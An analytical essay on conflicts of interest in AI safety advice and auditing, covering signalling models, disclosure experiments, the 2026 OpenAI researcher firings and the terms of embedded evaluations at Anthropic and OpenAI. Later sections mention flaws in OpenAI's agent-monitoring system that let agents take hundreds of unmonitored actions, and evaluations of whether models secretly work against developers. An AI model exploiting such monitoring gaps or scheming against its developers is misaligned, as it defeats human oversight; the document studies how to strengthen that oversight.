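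Wanting to avoid bias was not enough to prevent it, however. The researchers gave advisers the order they chose only 75% of the time, so they could separate the effect of the order from differences between the advisers who chose each one. Among advisers who got their chosen order and faced a conflict, those who saw the commission first recommended the paying product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who saw the draw first. The gap disappeared among advisers who got the opposite order, where those who wanted protection but learned of the commission first were about as self-serving as those who wanted to know the commission first but saw the draw first.

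Whoever briefs the advisers therefore has some power over their advice. In another experiment, third parties chose the order for an adviser. They were more likely to show the draw first if they earned money when the client got good advice than if they earned money when the adviser recommended the paying product. A manager who wants a favourable safety review could likewise influence it by opening the briefing with the launch date, without asking anyone to change a number.

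The sums in these experiments were small. The effect of the order in which advisers learned things did not change significantly when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or by 100, but only 110 advisers took part at the highest level, and even they had only about $15 at stake. Someone with a large holding of stock options might be more tempted to slant a report, and the order might then matter less.

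### Why a biased adviser can only report in grades

The standard model of shading is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows exactly how harmful something is, and a decision-maker knows only that the harm level, *m*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sends a message, which costs nothing and which nobody can check. The decision-maker then chooses a level of caution, *y*, and would like it to equal the harm. The adviser would like it to be lower by an amount *b*, the bias, which both of them know:

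decision-maker's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

adviser's loss = (*y* − (*m* − *b*))²

The decision-maker cannot rely on exact reports in this situation. If the decision-maker believed every number, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 who knew that the harm was 0.60 would report 0.55. A decision-maker who expected this would add 0.05 to every report, so the adviser would report 0.50 instead. Each further correction would lead to a lower report, until the numbers were uninformative.

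Coarse grades can survive because moving down a grade would take the decision-maker too far. The largest number of distinct grades, *N*, that an adviser can credibly use is the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, three grades give 0.6 and four give 1.2. The result must be below 1, so the adviser can use at most three. The table also gives the decision-maker's typical error (the root mean square) when the adviser uses as many grades as possible.

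| Bias, *b* | Most grades possible | Typical error in judging the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

The grades also cover unequal ranges of harm. For an adviser with a bias of 0.05 toward less caution, "low" covers harm from 0 to 0.53, "medium" from 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" anything above 0.87. The decision-maker sets caution at the midpoint of the reported range, so "low" leads to a caution level of 0.27 and "medium" to 0.70. If the harm is 0.60, the adviser prefers a caution level of 0.55. "Medium" leads to a level 0.15 above that and "low" to one 0.28 below it, so she truthfully reports "medium".

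An adviser who wants more caution than the decision-maker will report "low" for a narrow range of harm levels and "high" for a very broad one. A "high" from an adviser known to be alarmist therefore carries little information, as does a "low" from one known to favour release.

The adviser gains nothing from her bias in this model. The decision-maker allows for it, so the average level of caution is the same as it would be with honest reports. But that caution matches the actual harm less closely, which leaves both sides worse off. An adviser with a stake would do better if she could prove she was telling the truth, so she has reason to welcome checks on her work.

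A company with no stake in the release would also use words like "low" if its tests could not support a number, so not every vague safety grade results from such a conflict. The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows the size of the bias. An executive who underestimates it will be misled on average as well as poorly informed. If the executive can inspect the test logs, the adviser can support an exact claim with evidence, so the limit on grades no longer applies.

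Many release decisions also require only a yes or a no, which leaves less room for conflict. For example, suppose a chief executive would release any model with less than a 0.5% chance of a serious accident, while her safety adviser would accept only 0.2%. They disagree only about models with risks between those figures. The adviser can recommend against every model above 0.2%, and the executive should follow this advice if the average risk of the models he opposes is above 0.5%. If so many of them fall between 0.2% and 0.5% that the average drops below 0.5%, she will stop following his objections, even to a model with a 5% risk.

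### What a second adviser adds

An executive who distrusts one adviser can ask another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better than by consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to contest the other's exaggerations. One round of advice still cannot reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

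On this account, a second reviewer who owns the same shares as the first adds nothing. In a real company, the second reviewer can add something, because no one knows the true risk and the two may have run different tests. But their agreement will still be less reassuring than agreement between a product manager who wants to ship and a safety researcher whose team would grow if the model proved dangerous. The manager's and researcher's opposed stakes are useful only if both can see the evidence and speak freely.

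### Declaring the conflict

Disclosing an adviser's stake might help, since the decision-maker could then allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

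Advisers who earned more from high guesses exaggerated the value of the coins, and they exaggerated more when the people they advised knew how the advisers were paid. Those people discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure could leave them worse off. The advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected a discount, or they may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving fair warning.

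In a safety review, an adviser who believes the risk is 2% might report 1.5% if nobody knew about her shares, but 1% after declaring them. An executive who knows about the shares can tell that her estimate should be raised, but not by how much. If the executive adds a third to allow for her bias, the result is about 1.3%, which is further from her real belief than the 1.5% would have been.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money. When advisers had to disclose a conflict, or could choose to, more of them turned down the incentive that created it so that they could declare they had none. The benefit came from the advisers' choices and did not depend on the recipients' ability to correct biased advice.

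Most employees of an AI company cannot easily avoid a financial stake in it, because shares are part of their pay and they can sell only at certain times. A company that wants disclosure to help would have to offer people who advise on releases a way to avoid that stake, such as cash in place of shares. This would not remove their fear of losing their jobs.

### What unwelcome advice can cost

An adviser who owns no shares still has a stake if an alarming report could get her fired. That possibility became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

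All three had pressed for changes inside the company or in the industry. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes their last months at OpenAI. Balesni had written a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak worked with METR on its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Wang had signed the staff letter calling for a slowdown. Balesni had also posted in September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

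On 8 October, the researchers alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets. Korbak said he was told he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but nobody explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her she had accessed an executive's email, which she said she could still open only because the company had never removed an old permission.

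OpenAI denied the allegation. In a statement quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it fired the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

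The *Wall Street Journal* later reported how the case had begun. On 1 September, a news site published a story about a secret technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

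Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the email was not in itself a problem, which makes it harder to understand the reason she says she was given. The company has not said publicly what information anyone mishandled.

The reporting makes it less likely that OpenAI decided to remove three critics and then looked for an excuse, because a real leak had given it a reason to investigate. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had thought the original explanations were weak and probably pretexts, partly because they differed for each person. A leak inquiry could explain why such different cases ended on the same afternoon. But it does not show whether OpenAI would have been more lenient about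 the same breaches by people whose advice it liked. Balesni seems unsure. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him wishes it had been only a badly run investigation.

OpenAI's account is more credible if the company also dismisses employees who use disappearing messages or mishandle documents but have never criticised it. The best-known earlier case does not provide this comparison. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed, but he had also worked on safety.

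Secrecy rules can affect safety advisers most, even if nobody wants to punish them. Their work often requires them to talk to outside evaluators and researchers at other companies, so an investigator looking for employees who talk to outsiders will find them first. An engineer who only builds the model has less reason to make such contacts and so attracts less suspicion.

The effect on other advisers depends on what they believe happened, even if they are wrong. Suppose an employee would forfeit $1 million in options if dismissed. If she thinks a blunt warning carries a 2% chance of dismissal, her expected loss from giving it is $20,000. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 10%, the expected loss becomes $100,000. Her managers will then receive more guarded reports, even if they don't intend to fire anyone for bad news.

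Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm it. Dissent had been common before. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Wang's rough guess that the 1,386 people who signed the letter on slowing down made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If far fewer OpenAI employees sign the next such letter, that would support Korbak's account, though a change in the letter's demands could also reduce the number who sign.

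OpenAI could make it less risky for advisers to speak candidly, without revealing its secrets, by writing rules on which channels staff may use with outside evaluators and what they may share. An adviser would then know in advance whether a conversation would put her job at risk. Korbak has asked AI companies for such rules.

### An adviser with a published estimate

Three weeks before the dismissals, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed the prominent pessimist Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He also sits on the company's board as a non-voting observer.

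How far Christiano's role is advisory depends on the committee's powers. OpenAI created the committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee now has final authority over the release of new models. If so, Christiano can help stop a release as a member of the committee, but as a member of the company's board he can only argue against one.

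In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within one year, and 15% within three. Taken literally, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if control has not already been lost. He warns against taking them literally, and says they are meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

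A high estimate is different from a bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense, which means wanting a different decision from the decision-maker even when both know the same facts. Christiano may want what a cautious executive wants but believe that the danger is greater, in which case sharing evidence could bring them closer together. If he also demanded a lower risk than the executive before approving a release, some of the disagreement would remain.

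His estimate also does not determine how he should judge a particular model, because it covers the whole industry. If he thought that OpenAI's next release would account for a tenth of the 4%, he would put its risk at 0.4%. That is below the break-even figure of 0.5% in the earlier examples, so he could approve the release without contradicting himself. Observers would be wrong to treat his approval as proof that he had softened, or to expect him to oppose every model.

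He has stakes of his own, some favoring caution and others favoring release. His reputation rests partly on having taken these risks seriously for years, so lowering his estimate could embarrass him. But a committee member who objects too often may lose the other members' attention, which gives him a reason to save his objections for the worst cases. The foundation he serves also holds a significant equity stake in the company, so the foundation's board oversees the safety of products whose success would make the foundation wealthier, even if no member personally gains.

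In one respect, Christiano has avoided a conflict of interest rather than just declaring it. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, but will take no part in its model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI. The government loses an expert evaluator, but it does not have to guess how much to discount his advice.

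OpenAI benefits from Christiano's appointment whether or not it follows his advice, because a respected critic on the board makes its oversight look more credible. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If he argues against a release in private and loses, outsiders will learn of it only if he or the company makes it public.

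## Auditors and outside reviewers

Most people cannot inspect an AI developer's evidence, so they rely on auditors. An auditor is a person or organization that takes no part in the release decision and checks the evidence or the developer's conclusions from it. Even an auditor who owns no shares in the developer and has no job there can acquire a stake, because the developer usually invites the auditor, supplies the documents and decides whether to invite the auditor back.

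### Experts hired by one side

Courts have long worried that expert witnesses' judgments shift toward the side that hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested for this shift, called an allegiance effect. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard measures of risk. The researchers deceived some of the experts into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

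Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, and the largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap that size would mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert outscored a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which relies on judgments about traits such as remorse, than on the Static-99R, which is based mostly on facts such as past convictions.

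Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, differences in knowledge or prior belief probably don't explain the gap between the two groups. But every expert worked for one of the two sides, so the gap doesn't show which group's opinions had shifted. The effect may also be larger in real trials, where lawyers can pick experts whose past opinions suit them and hire them again.

In a trial, each side can hire an expert, and their opposing biases may partly cancel out. An AI developer's auditor usually faces no opposing expert, so nobody is paid to challenge the auditor's judgment if it becomes biased toward the developer.

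The forensic experts may have believed their scores, or they may have adjusted them to please a client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an auditor working for one of them, and all read the same information about the company. The auditors gave their client a valuation. They also gave a private one, and the researchers rewarded them for making it close to impartial experts' judgment.

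In an experiment that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, people playing a seller's auditor gave higher valuations than people playing a buyer's auditor, even in private. The private gap was about 30%. Participants who were only flattering a client would have stopped when they were paid for accuracy, so many participants had probably come to believe their figures. They had no professional licence or reputation to protect, however, so the size of the gap may not carry over to working auditors.

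Neither penalties for lying nor disclosure is likely to correct a figure that the auditor believes. That leaves changing the relationship itself.

### Changing the relationship in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment in a real market for audits, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers left about half of 473 factories under this system and moved the others, chosen at random, to a new one, in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors' pay under the new system also depended on their accuracy.

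Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

The random choice of factories shows that the reform as a whole caused these changes. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

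The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered, because the random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. An auditor might have become honest because the factory could no longer drop him, or because an engineer might catch a false reading. The accuracy pay started later, but for the whole reformed group at once, so a difference between the two years could also reflect experience.

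The researchers also did not ask auditors what they privately believed. But many of the readings auditors reported under the old system fell just below the legal limit. Honest mistakes would have scattered on both sides of it, so auditors probably invented many of these readings rather than reaching them through motivated weighting.

An engineer can measure a chimney again, but nobody can go back and measure whether the chance of a catastrophe from an AI system was really "very low". If the Gujarat audits improved mainly because auditors feared a second reading, an AI audit system that copied only the random assignment and the central payment would bring a smaller improvement.

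### How a developer can influence its auditor

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged its evidence, mainly a staff survey, too weak to support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion on other grounds.

A developer can get a lenient auditor without pressuring anyone, because it chooses whom to invite. Suppose four competent evaluators would honestly put a model's risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. A developer that knows their leanings can invite the first and receive an honest estimate well below the group's median of 0.75%. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

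Payment is the most obvious tie between evaluators and developers. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs developers to invite it back, because only a handful of companies can let it study an unreleased frontier model. A non-profit whose reputation rests on such work therefore has a reason to avoid offending any of them.

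Access to evidence affects what an auditor can find. Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the risk report, with an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. But METR saw only summaries of the company's follow-up conversations with staff, and did not examine whether Anthropic had good reasons to keep the private evidence out of the public report.

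Timing can weaken a review even when no one intends it to. METR began its review on 6 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April, and published both final versions in May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Tests before a release can also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, although a model can do harm inside the company long before then.

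A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to inspect METR's review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers if Anthropic had removed any. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It used neither power, and the critical review appeared in full.

A veto can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and developers veto two in five of those. Of every ten reviews, five favourable and three critical ones would appear, so readers would think 37.5% of reviews were critical instead of 50%. Anthropic limited this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that the review never came out.

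This one case is weak evidence that Anthropic would publish any criticism, because METR had agreed that the risk was very low and publication did the company little harm. A developer has far more reason to veto a review in which the auditor calls its model dangerous, and no such review has yet tested the arrangement.

Social ties can also influence reviewers. The two organisations discussed the private material in a shared Slack channel, which is an efficient way to settle factual questions but can also make the two staffs feel like colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning from Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva about "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies, who often share friends, networks and ideas about which risks matter. This could bias estimates in either direction. An evaluator may trust a developer's safety team because she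 knows its members, or may overrate a danger because everyone she knows worries about it.

### The terms of METR's later work

METR wrote in its review that it aimed to move towards agreements that let companies redact information but not veto publication. Its next large publication, later in May, came close to this. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's announcement, copied in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company's redactions had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

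The next pilot had stricter terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

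| Work | What the public received | What the company could remove | Could the evaluators reveal a removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | The full review | Sensitive information, or the whole review | Yes |
| Frontier Risk Report | A report on four companies | Private evidence | Yes |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | No |

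OpenAI had a sensible reason to want only a summary published, because a detailed account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. That reason does not justify hiding that something was redacted. If evaluators are not allowed to disclose redactions, readers cannot tell whether a report leaves out security details or embarrassing findings. METR and Redwood Research said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

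### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's policy now sets conditions for a formal external review of a risk report, and they are better than the terms METR worked under in one important respect. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review, so Anthropic has no general veto. Reviewers also comment on whether the company's redactions were reasonable and whether the redacted material affects any disagreement between them and Anthropic.

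The ban on financial interests covers reviewers and their superiors, and none of them may have a family member, partner or housemate who works at Anthropic. They may have old friends and former colleagues there, and the policy does not address whether a reviewer may take a job at Anthropic soon after the review.

Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and says it should not pick teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. This standard is weak, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would meet it, even though losing one of these clients could ruin the firm.

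Since version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees have no shares, so this is a real check on a company looking for a lenient reviewer. However, Anthropic still draws up the list, so the trust can reject a bad candidate but may never hear about a better one who isn't on it.

The trust itself can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

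Otherwise, Anthropic must get a full review only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it underestimates a model's abilities, it therefore misses the review most likely to reveal the mistake. Reviewing reports on a fixed schedule or at random would avoid this flaw.

Timing remains a weakness too. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments may arrive more than five weeks after the board saw the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

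### Separating payment from choice

Other proposals would further loosen the ties between developers and auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious company deception, but nobody yet knows how to conduct such an audit. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second soon.

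To protect auditors' independence, they recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. People who move between an AI company and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period, which would fill the gap in Anthropic's rules about future jobs. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They only urge people to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

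Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if AI companies had to be audited. Their recommendations may well be right, but a reader should treat that interest the same way as a developer's interest in weak audits.

In their November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat reform. An administrator would manage the fund and, if a company disputed a finding, could use a reserve to pay a second panel of evaluators to examine it. This is about as close as an AI audit can get to sending an engineer back to measure a chimney's emissions again, although the panel would often be repeating a judgment rather than a measurement.

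Under the plan, an evaluator who could not get the necessary evidence would report that the evidence was insufficient, and this would count as a valid result. A company would then gain less by withholding documents. A neutral authority would settle disputes over what the company had to hand over.

A fund cannot do much about shared social circles because the pool of qualified evaluators is small, by Kalkar and colleagues' own account. If only five organisations can assess a frontier model, a random draw will keep sending the same people back to the same companies. The administrator could also become a target for lobbying. Companies are unlikely to give up their choice of evaluator voluntarily, so the plan would need a law to enforce it.

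The laws passed in 2026 do not go that far. From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by someone competent and financially independent of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law as requiring a developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer hires its own auditor and presumably pays the bill. The requirement of financial independence can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it can hardly exclude one whom the developer pays for the audit.

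Illinois will require audits but let companies choose their auditors, as Gujarat did before the experiment. Gujarat's old system shows that requiring companies to hire an auditor does not by itself produce honest audits. The results in Illinois may not be as bad, because AI evaluators have public reputations and journalists read their reports. The Illinois audit checks whether a company complied with the law, so an auditor could find that the company had followed its published safety framework without agreeing with the company's harm estimates.

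In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors and verifiers. SB 813 lets organisations apply for state recognition as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may keep out unqualified or obviously conflicted auditors, but developers will still be able to choose the most sympathetic auditor on the register. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

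### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment addresses access and timing more directly. Charnock and colleagues define it as giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

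Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Developers would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information, and serious concerns they left unresolved would go to their board or a similar body.

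Evaluators who work in the developer's offices and eat lunch with the safety team every day for a year could start to see the company as its staff do. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding makes evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. But evaluators in the building are harder to mislead with a carefully chosen set of documents. Rotating them between companies would help keep them from adopting the staff's view, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

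In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, soon set out what would make such work credible. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or offer any payment that depends on the findings. Developers should also embed several organisations and let them reveal where they disagree, which would make it harder to deflect criticism by citing one sympathetic report.

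Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators employee-level access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said the team had six members. One of the specialists, Jacob Krell, welcomed the step but thought that six people could not audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

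Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Accenture arrangement as a partnership to create a full evaluation practice. An evaluator that builds a new line of business with the company it evaluates may struggle to meet the forum's condition about other commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers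 and whether OpenAI would notice.

Apollo Research's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what employees tell it, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so, so readers at least know where to look.

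OpenAI also approves employees in advance for conversations with Apollo Research. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

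An approved list can hide a problem even if everyone on it is honest. If 5% of staff know of a serious fault, interviews with 20 randomly chosen employees have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. That chance could fall close to zero if the company left everyone who had complained about the fault off the list. Nothing suggests that OpenAI drew up its list this way, but assessors could remove the doubt by choosing names at random themselves. Employees would also have to feel safe talking to the assessors, which may be difficult so soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders.

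Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of a sale gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but if the report is right, Goodfire has also shown that it is unusually willing to refuse its client.

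By the end of November, the new arrangements had produced contracts and access, but little evidence that outsiders could use to judge them. METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks, and Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI had only just begun. METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, but those findings came from the summer pilot. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The clearest sign of success would be a release that a company delayed or changed because of what an embedded evaluator found.

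### Bias among AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluators' own judgments shift toward the companies that invite them. Kalkar and colleagues want institutions to treat such bias as foreseeable, but they cite research on forensic science and expert judgment in general, not studies of AI evaluators. Murrie's and Moore's findings and the evidence from Gujarat make an allegiance effect likely, but its size among AI evaluators is unknown.

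The bias could also make evaluators too harsh. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, with little involvement from Google DeepMind, examined a safety argument the company had published. One of their aims was to investigate the value of external review, and finding nothing wrong would have done little to show that value. However, each reviewer read the argument and listed concerns alone before the joint analysis, so that an early opinion could not sway the others. Later, two of them checked the logic of separate parts and then criticised each other's work.

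The reviewers' distance from DeepMind made its safety argument harder to assess. They spent about four person-months on the review but could not tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to release the model. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the argument, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They recommend that reviewers ask a developer at the start what its argument is for and which decision it supports. Reviewers who keep their distance from a developer may therefore be less biased but still misjudge what they are reviewing.

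Researchers could measure the allegiance effect by copying Murrie's design. They would give evaluators the same anonymous risk report, tell half of them that the developer had commissioned the review and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their harm estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

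*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people. A gap of 0.85, the largest that Murrie and colleagues found, would take 22 evaluators in each group, but a gap of 0.4 would take 98, which may be more than this small field can supply. Having each evaluator assess several reports would reduce the number needed.

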